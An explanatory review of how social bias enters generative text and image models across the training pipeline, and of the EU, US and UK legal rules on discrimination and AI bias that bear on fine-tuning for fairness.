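# Fine-tuning generative models for fairness: legal requirements and bias mitigation across the training pipeline

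## What is bias in a generative model, and at which stages can it be changed?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Both kinds learn statistical patterns from material on the web, including how it portrays men and women, ethnic groups, or disabled people. Fine-tuning for fairness means training a finished model further to change those patterns, usually alongside corrections to the data beforehand and to the outputs afterwards.

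Bias here means social bias, which *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines as disparate treatment of social groups, or disparate outcomes for them, arising from historical and structural inequalities of power. The paper divides social bias into two types of harm.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs, and it scores women's CVs lower than those of men with the same experience. This is a harm by decision ("allocational" in the technical literature), because the women lose a chance at a job. Lawyers call it direct discrimination if the applicant's sex itself lowers the score, and indirect discrimination if a neutral rule, such as a penalty for career gaps that falls mostly on mothers, lowers women's scores without sufficient justification.

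Representational harm comes from how a model depicts people, and it can occur without any decision being made about them. Examples include an image model that always draws engineers as men and one that renders one group's faces less faithfully than another's. Gallegos and colleagues give an example in text, using two questions about a data engineer that are identical except for the engineer's gender. The answer about the man discusses finding useful data sources, while the answer about the woman discusses acquiring technical skills, as if she did not have them yet. Depictions can also influence later decisions. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common a group really is.

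### How developers make a generative model

Most companies do not disclose their methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a useful exception. It documents six language models and releases them with their pretraining data, code and intermediate versions.

The first stage is data collection. The K2 team gathered web text, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Synthetic text matters for bias because, as Gallegos and colleagues note, a model trained on another model's output may inherit or even amplify that model's biases.

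Pretraining comes next and takes the most computation. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict each next token a little better. It was then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text, followed by 13.3 days of post-training. The computation for each stage can be compared directly for an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining, against 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for preference training at the same scale. The two later stages together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, which largely explains why people who want to correct a model usually do it after pretraining.

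A model that has only been pretrained, called a "base model", is awkward to use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it treats an instruction as text to complete, so it may answer a question with three more questions. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model further on example requests and good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It takes fewer resources to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays frozen. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common kind. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, and Türkoğlu reports that it allows a 65-billion-parameter model to be fine-tuned in less than 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

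Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO can be quick. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a European Portuguese model for which this step took 12 hours on 64 specialised chips, using 478,000 pairs.

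The next stage is deployment, when someone builds the model into a website or app and adds standing instructions and filters. The model may then be used for a purpose its developer didn't anticipate, such as hiring.

### How a model turns a prompt into text or a picture

A language model generates text one token at a time. The network represents each token of the text so far as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the others, which is how "river" helps to settle the meaning of "bank". The network then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 250,000 tokens in most K2 models. The software either draws a token according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Bias at this level is a difference in probabilities, for example when the same word is more likely to follow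 "The man was known for" than "The woman was known for". The rule for choosing tokens also affects how often a word appears. If "he" has a 60% probability at some point and the software always takes the most likely token, "he" appears there 100% of the time.

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion has three parts. The text encoder, often a ready-made network called CLIP, turns the prompt into numbers. The denoising network is trained on real images to which the developer has added random noise, and it learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, using the encoded prompt to guide the estimate. Training and generation both work on a compressed version of the image, so the third part, the image decoder, expands the result into pixels.

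### Where bias enters

Training data are the most obvious likely source of bias, and researchers have now measured the link for image models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. They counted how often each gender appears in images whose captions mention a given category. A straight-line fit on those counts predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation and leaves about a third of the bias unexplained, but it is much better evidence than researchers had when they simply assumed that the data were responsible.

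Does a model merely copy the imbalance in its data, or make it worse? Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, took 62 occupations, generated 500 Stable Diffusion images for each of four plain prompts per occupation ("A photo of the face of an engineer" and the like), and had a classifier guess the gender of each face. For "engineer", women made up about 10% of the generated images and 25% of the training images. To average over occupations they used

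A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in generated images and T the percentage in training images. A positive A means that the model has moved further from an even split than its data. For "engineer" A is 40 − 25 = 15 points, and the average over all occupations was 12.57.

This is odd, since models are trained to fit their data. The explanation lies mostly in the captions. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. An explicit gender word appears in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Many training images of engineers therefore have captions equivalent to "female engineer", while the test prompts use only "engineer". Women appear in 40% of the engineer images whose captions contain a gender word, but in 10% of those whose captions don't. The model also produced women 10% of the time, so for engineers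 the gap disappears when the comparison is limited to training images with captions like the prompts.

Some amplification of gender bias remains on average across all occupations. Excluding captions with gender words reduced the average from 12.57 to 8.66 points, choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35, about a third of the original figure. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, 0.68 points remained. This figure somewhat understates the amplification, because a caption that says "female" nearly always yields a woman. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05.

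A person who types "engineer" still gets one woman in ten pictures, but the diagnosis shifts from a flaw in the training process towards the way people write captions, which developers can rewrite. This correction has been slow to spread, and Smith and colleagues still list the 10% against 25% as an example of amplification. The study behind the correction covers only two early versions of Stable Diffusion, English text and binary gender. It also could not isolate the contribution of the CLIP text encoder, whose training data are not public.

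There is at least one place where amplification is real, and it comes after training. Image generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how hard the program pushes the picture towards the prompt. At each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = blank + w × (prompted − blank)

With w = 1 there is no extra push towards the prompt. Users usually prefer a higher w because the pictures then match the prompt better. Guidance weights each image by the probability of the prompt given that image, raised to the power w. As a simplified example, suppose a blank prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and the prompt "engineer" is twice as probable given a picture of a man as given a picture of a woman. Women then make up a third of the engineers at w = 1, but only 11% at w =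 3, where the odds are eight to one in favour of men.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured this on 33 occupations. On FLUX.2, a recent image model, the share of women shifted by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the most and least favourable of five guidance settings. The model and prompt stayed the same across settings, so mismatched captions cannot account for the shift. In a second test, on 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, stronger guidance exaggerated the majority gender in 96.2% of cases for male-dominated jobs, but in only 39.6% for female-dominated ones. They attribute this difference to the blank prompt, which leans towards women in this model, and to the formula subtracting the blank estimate, which pushes the result towards men.

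The evidence is weaker for other points at which bias may enter. Smith and colleagues argue that the compression step may discard details that are rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones or facial structures, and that the decoder cannot recover them. This is plausible, but they infer it from how compression works.

In language models, preference training brings in the views of the people who rank the outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, about 40 mostly English-speaking people did the ranking. Türkoğlu notes that the model showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of gender and social bias. In this case, training the model to be more helpful did not also make it fairer.

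Testing and deployment can add bias without changing the model's weights. Gallegos and colleagues mention benchmarks that do not resemble the eventual users, average scores that hide a gap between groups, and models that make decisions without the human reviewer their developers assumed.

### Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing

The usual way of sorting bias corrections predates generative models and comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a few categories, such as "will repay" and "will default". Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing corrects the model after training. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found 341 publications on such methods for tabular data, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing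 (some used more than one). The methods also require different kinds of access. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), pre-processing suits people who have the training data but perhaps not the model, while post-processing mostly works on outputs and needs neither the data nor the training algorithm.

This division fits generative models badly. It works for a credit classifier, since one bank may well own the data, the model and the decisions. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or an open language model is doing in-processing from their own point of view, because they choose the objective and change the weights. But they start from a model that someone else pretrained on data they never saw, and their work comes very late in the model's development.

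Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) pointed out in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* that pre- and in-processing would mean retraining a large model from scratch, while post-processing would ignore its weights. They proposed a class in between, "intra-processing", which takes a trained model and a new dataset and produces corrected weights. Most people would now call that fine-tuning. Gallegos and colleagues also have four classes, but they use "intra-processing" for methods that change how a trained model behaves *without* further training, for instance by altering the probabilities from which the software draws the next word. They put fine-tuning objectives under "in-training" and count prompts as pre-processing because prompts are inputs.

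A simpler way to classify methods is by when they act relative to training. Pre-processing works on the data before a training or fine-tuning run, and in-processing changes the run itself. Post-processing happens after the weights are fixed and can act on prompts, sampling, the model's internal activations or the finished output. The table uses this classification.

| Stage | What people can change | Who has the access | Class |
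|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, filters, balance between groups, captions, synthetic text | The original developer; outsiders only if the data are open | Pre-processing |
| Pretraining | Training objective, weight given to each example, choice of text encoder and image compressor | The original developer, or someone with a similar computing budget | In-processing |
| Fine-tuning | Example data; objective; whether all weights move or only an adapter | The original developer; anyone who can download the weights; customers, where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service | Pre-processing for the data, in-processing for the rest |
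| Preference training | Who ranks the answers and by what instructions; reward model | As for fine-tuning | Pre-processing for the rankings, in-processing for the rest |
| Generation | Sampling rule, guidance scale, internal activations | Whoever runs the weights; customers of a closed service get only the settings it offers | Post-processing ("intra-processing" in Gallegos and colleagues) |
| Deployment | Standing instructions, additions to prompts, filters, rewriting, human review | The business that uses the model; partly the individual user | Post-processing (prompts are "pre-processing" in Gallegos and colleagues) |

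A company that rents a closed model can usually change only the stages in the last two rows, plus fine-tuning if the developer sells it. The original developer can change every stage, but often acts at the bottom of the table as well. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) objects to this habit, using DALL-E 2 as its example. The model drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", so OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model. The paper proposes instead that developers watch a bias form during training and rebalance the data before it becomes fixed.

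The complaint seems a little harsh for harm by depiction, since people see the picture, and the added words did change it. It is stronger for harm by decision, because nobody can make a CV score fair by inserting "female" at random into applications. Anyone who obtains the weights without the wrapper also gets the original bias. Acting earlier requires the training data and a record of how the model developed, which outsiders rarely have. The K2 team published 380 intermediate checkpoints, so for those six models at least, anyone with enough computing power can look for when a bias appears.

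## What does the law require of those who build and use generative models?

Discrimination law, most of which is older than machine learning, forbids unfavourable treatment of people whatever tool a business uses. Newer rules, above all the EU's AI Act, require companies to check and document their systems before those systems harm anyone. The older law works reasonably well when the harm comes from a decision, such as a biased CV score. It mostly does not cover harm from the way a model depicts people, and the newer rules do little to fill that gap.

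### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds: sex, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) explains how these rules apply to generative models. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, as when a company announces it won't hire people of a certain ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a German company might demand flawless written German for a job that doesn't need it. The rule doesn't mention ethnicity, but it mostly excludes people whose families came from elsewhere.

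A company can defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing an objective justification, meaning that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A law firm whose staff draft precise German documents could probably justify a German language requirement, but a warehouse probably could not.

Direct discrimination has much narrower exceptions. In employment, the characteristic must be a genuine and determining requirement of the job, meaning that the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire someone who lacks it. A business providing goods or services may sometimes treat men and women differently if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. EU law allows almost no such defence for ethnic origin.

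Intent is irrelevant to both direct and indirect discrimination in the EU. If an employer uses a model to pick candidates and the model marks down immigrants, the employer is responsible even if it can prove this was an accident.

Most examples of AI discrimination so far look indirect because they consist of statistical disadvantages, though some scholars classify part of them as direct. The classification affects which defences are available. An employer may try to justify a CV-scoring model by showing that its scores predict job performance, but cannot use that argument if a court decides that the model lowers scores because of ethnicity itself.

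### Why generated text and images fit badly

Both definitions assume that someone has done something to another person, such as refusing them a job, a loan or a flat. There is often no such act when a model generates a sentence or picture.

The closest precedents are two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice about remarks on hiring. In *Feryn*, a company director said publicly that he would not recruit "immigrants". In a later case, a speaker on Italian radio said that he would not give gay people jobs. The court held that such remarks can be direct discrimination, even if no recruitment is under way, because they deter people from applying. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from the judgments: the remark must be public, have a real link to the employer's recruitment policy, and have a decisive influence on hiring (at least in the eyes of the group affected).

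Suppose an online shop's chatbot writes that gay people should not be hired. The remark is arguably public, because the same model will probably tell other customers something similar. But the chatbot has nothing to do with the shop's recruitment, and few people would take its output for company policy, so the remark does not meet the test for direct discrimination. It isn't indirect discrimination either, because it isn't neutral. The answer could change if the shop used the same chatbot to recruit staff.

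One possible solution is to treat the whole system as the neutral practice. Hacker and colleagues compare this to a nightclub's use of bouncers, which is neutral even if some bouncers turn people away because of their ethnicity. A court could then examine the chatbot's overall effect on a group. The original problem would remain, however, because the claimant would still have to show a specific disadvantage in a field that the law covers.

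Hacker and colleagues think harassment is a better fit. EU law defines it as unwanted conduct, related to a protected characteristic, that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. A public chatbot is a service, so an insulted customer does not have to show any link to a job. The difficulty is that "environment" usually implies repetition. Germany's federal labour court once held that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet did not meet the threshold, noting that it affected a very small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues reply that conversation is a chatbot's core service, and that courts should presume a model's insults recur unless the company proves otherwise. This seems reasonable, since the company can rerun the prompt and the customer often can't see anyone else's answers. It remains a proposal, and in 2024 they found hardly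 any case law on AI discrimination of any kind.

These rules do little about an image model that draws one woman for every nine men when asked for engineers. No single picture is at fault, and the imbalance appears only across many of them. A woman who sued would have to connect the pictures to a definite loss, such as a job she didn't get, and Hacker and colleagues expect that link to be too weak in most cases. The pictures are also unlikely to be hostile enough to count as harassment. The same goes for a milder stereotype in text, such as "men are more boring than women".

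A court would also lack an agreed measure of balance. It could ask for equal numbers of each group, numbers proportional to each group's share of the population or the occupation, some desired future share, or random selection. If a claim did succeed, however, Hacker and colleagues argue that the developer could not defend itself by saying that its model mirrors the world. Discrimination law exists partly to stop people repeating old patterns, so in their view the developer would at least have to make reasonable efforts to diversify its training data or outputs.

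German courts have allowed some gendered language but not all of it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman whose bank used only the masculine word for "customer" in its forms, because people still used that word to cover everyone. In 2021 a Frankfurt court decided that a railway company discriminated directly by making online customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", with no option for non-binary people. A German chatbot that writes in the generic masculine is therefore probably lawful for now. Making its language more inclusive could even cause trouble in some settings, since Saxony-Anhalt and Bavaria have banned schools from using gender-inclusive characters, such as an asterisk inside a noun.

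Discrimination is also hard to prove. A person who receives one biased answer seldom has the statistics to show a pattern, and may not know whether the fault lies with the training data, the developer's later adjustments or the instructions a business gave the model. Passing a standard bias test is weak evidence that a system is fair. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a system that discriminates can pass common tests.

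Regulators have had more success where an algorithm controls access to something. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements was discriminatory, and that France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. The campaign group Global Witness had shown a large gender gap in who saw which jobs. Deciding who sees a vacancy is much closer to a hiring decision than generating a picture of an engineer is. Discrimination law probably applies as usual when a business uses a language model for hiring, lending or letting.

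### The AI Act's duties on bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a product-safety law. It regulates systems before and during their sale or use, and does little to help individual victims win compensation. Its strict duties on bias cover only "high-risk" systems, which are those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary image generator or general chatbot is in neither group.

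Article 10(2)(f) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It emphasizes feedback loops, which occur, for instance, when a hiring model's choices become next year's training examples. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

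Article 10 of the AI Act contains no fairness measure or threshold, so a provider can comply without reaching any particular level of fairness. It also concentrates on data, although some bias comes from elsewhere, such as the guidance scale of an image generator. The Act's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights should cover some of this other bias. Article 10 doesn't explain what a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model should do about pretraining data it never saw. A new Article 4a allows companies to use special-category data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

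None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

Systems on the market before those dates can generally stay there without complying, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's recital on the grace period doesn't make clear whether fine-tuning a hiring model to remove a bias counts as a significant change. If it does, providers have an incentive to leave old models uncorrected, because correcting them would trigger the full set of duties.

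Deployers of high-risk systems will have lighter duties from the same dates. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

### General-purpose models, and when a fine-tuner becomes a provider

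Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office. The parts relevant to bias must describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned the data, and any methods it used to detect identifiable biases. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content.

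These duties require disclosure, so a provider that documents a serious gender bias and leaves it in place has met them. Outsiders may never see what the provider documented about the bias, because only the training summary is public. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk". The exemption covers many of the models that other people most often fine-tune.

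The provider of a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, so signatories must assess it only if they separately identify it as a systemic risk because it threatens fundamental rights.

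Fine-tuning can turn a company into a provider in two ways, one of which depends on how much computation it uses. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The company then has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new data.

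A third is a high threshold, since supervised fine-tuning and preference training together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining for a model of GPT-3's size. Someone who trains a LoRA adapter to balance the genders in an image model's output will almost certainly stay below it.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company also becomes the provider of an AI system that was not already high-risk if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, regardless of how much computation it uses. For example, a recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants will have the duties in Article 10 from December 2027. A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, also becomes its provider.

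### The unfinished European standard on bias

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. For bias, that standard will be EN 18283, still in draft as prEN 18283. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it covers the assessment and treatment of bias in both data and system design. This would partly make up for Article 10's focus on data. An older technical specification on unwanted bias covers only classification and regression models, which output categories and numbers respectively, and *Standardised bias?* points out that it is not a full standard.

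The draft defines its subject awkwardly. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, describes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read alone, this would let a company write its own definition of bias. The danger is limited for hiring or credit, because the scope places the draft in the context of the AI Act and a company's specification can't exempt it from discrimination law. For generated pictures of engineers, where the law sets hardly any minimum, the company's specification may be the only standard for judging bias.

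The draft bias standard opened for public comment in October 2026, Napolitano reports. The quality management standard was about to enter the same stage in late October 2025, failed its first vote with 1,288 comments, and gained official recognition on 14 October 2026. If the bias standard also takes about a year, it will be recognised around October 2027, less than two months before the first deadline.

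People who comment on a draft standard now may not influence its first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, decided that a draft can skip its final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments left for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. The drafting is confidential, and the European Ombudsman called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

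### United States: employment and the four-fifths guideline

American law relies mostly on older civil-rights statutes, each covering one field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate-treatment claims generally require proof of intent, unlike direct-discrimination claims in the EU, so disparate-impact claims are especially important for software.

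The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black than white workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. Congress later wrote the doctrine into statute. In a case about a CV-ranking model, the applicants would generally first have to show that the model causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then prove that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicants can win by showing that it refused an equally useful alternative with less impact. A corrected version of the same model could be such an alternative, so good fine-tuning methods may weaken an employer's defence.

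Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard the initial disparity as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. This rule of thumb guides enforcement, but a ratio on either side of four-fifths does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

Developers may be liable for discrimination even when the employer makes the final hiring decision. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software.

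In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue, but they must now find the lawyers and statisticians themselves.

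### Credit and housing

The change has gone further in consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and a federal rule, Regulation B, implements it. For decades Regulation B referred to an "effects test", the credit equivalent of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* calls this a first in the law's nearly 50 years and says most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its supervision and was seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

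Much of the dispute is about the statute's wording. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act refer to the effects of an action, and the Supreme Court relied on that language when it approved disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such language. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore welcomes the rule as a return to what Congress wrote. But the old Regulation B cited legislative history showing that Congress wanted the test from *Griggs* to apply to lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by consumer lawyers, opposes the rule, as its title indicates.

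Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Borrowers have five years to sue, so a lender that dropped its bias tests in July 2026 would risk liability if a court disagreed with the bureau before 2031.

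The Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court ruled that it does in 2015, and a housing department can't overrule the Court by changing its own regulations. The Court also required proof that the challenged policy causes the disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough. The act covers mortgages as well as rentals and sales, so a bank that uses the same model for car loans and home loans may be subject to federal disparate-impact rules only for the home loans.

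### State and city rules

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover employment, housing, credit and services open to the public, and that expressly address automated tools. A lender there may still face a disparate-impact claim under state law, even though the federal bureau has abandoned such claims.

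California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to software that screens, ranks or assesses applicants, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did, how well, and how they responded to the results, which gives companies a practical reason to test. Colorado has repealed its broader law on AI discrimination, which the AI company xAI had challenged in court.

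New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, a disclosure law, in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit of the tool each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates, so an employer could publish a ratio far below four-fifths and keep using the tool without violating it, although the published ratio would give evidence to anyone suing under Title VII. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds that this kind of rule, which requires people to test, audit, report or adjust a system's outputs, is the most common method of regulating AI bias.

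### The federal rule on "unbiased AI"

The US government also has a purchasing rule based on a quite different meaning of "bias". A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the large language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising historical accuracy and objectivity and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology.

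One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini did this in 2024, when it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and Founding Fathers. Yet the first draft of the government's contract terms, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so a model that produces only images seems to fall outside the rule.

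The main risk for developers who fine-tune for fairness is hidden steering. Secret additions to users' prompts, like OpenAI's in DALL-E 2, are hard to reconcile with the neutrality principle. Training a model to give equally accurate answers about men and women should cause no difficulty. There is a large uncertain area between these cases. For example, the order provides no test for deciding whether a model that writes stories in which half the engineers are women has corrected a stereotype or misrepresented the workforce.

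Implementation is incomplete. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how agencies should apply the order. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May. The standard contract terms were still a draft in August, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the government to remove the principles from them because they considered the principles ill-defined. The rule binds only companies that sell to the federal government, but a vendor may prefer to maintain one version of its model for all its customers.

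### United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Equality Act 2010 covers nine characteristics and, like European law, prohibits direct discrimination, indirect discrimination unless it is justified, and harassment. It also requires public bodies to actively consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had declined to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, but this did not excuse the police. A council that buys a language model could be in the same position.

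Data protection law adds a separate requirement to use personal data fairly. In its guidance on AI, the data regulator divides technical corrections into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. It warns that complying with data protection law does not guarantee compliance with the Equality Act, or vice versa. The regulator put this guidance under review after Parliament changed the data protection rules in June 2025.

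### The rules compared

In the table, an outcome rule judges how people fare, a process rule requires certain work, and a disclosure rule requires information.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it demands | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU equality directives, through national law | Employers; businesses serving the public | Outcome, with a justification defence for indirect discrimination | In force |
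| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems, including some fine-tuners | Process | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, deployer duties | Businesses and public bodies that use high-risk systems | Process | Same dates |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, with exemptions for open models | Disclosure; also process for models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
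| Title VII | US employers with at least 15 staff | Outcome, with a business-necessity defence | In force; federal agencies no longer prioritise disparate impact |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | US lenders | Outcome | Effects test gone from the regulation since 21 July 2026; courts may differ |
| Fair Housing Act | US landlords, sellers and mortgage lenders | Outcome | Supreme Court precedent still allows disparate-impact claims |
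| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Employers, landlords, lenders and public-facing businesses | Outcome | Adopted December 2025 |
| California employment regulations | Employers and their agents | Outcome, plus record-keeping | In force since October 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated screening | Disclosure, through a yearly audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
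| US "unbiased AI" purchasing rule | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Outcome and disclosure, through contracts | Agencies applying it; standard terms still a draft in August 2026 |
| UK Equality Act | Employers, service providers and public bodies | Outcome; also process for public bodies | In force |
| UK data protection law | Organisations that use personal data | Process and disclosure | In force; regulator put its AI guidance under review in 2025 |

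## How does a legal requirement become a target for a model?

A developer has to turn a law against discrimination into a fairness target before using it to train or test a model. The target consists of a protected characteristic, a measure, the value that the measure should have, and a tolerance for deviations from that value. The law usually specifies the characteristic and leaves most of the rest open. Of the tolerances in the examples below, only the first comes from an official guideline.

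| Model | Characteristic | Measure | Value | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener in the US | Sex | Women's selection rate divided by men's | 1 | Down to 0.8 |
| Image model asked for engineers | Perceived gender | Share of pictures that show women | 50% | 5 points either way |
| Chatbot that scores job applications | Ethnicity, signalled by name | Average difference in score between identical applications | 0 | 1 point out of 100 |

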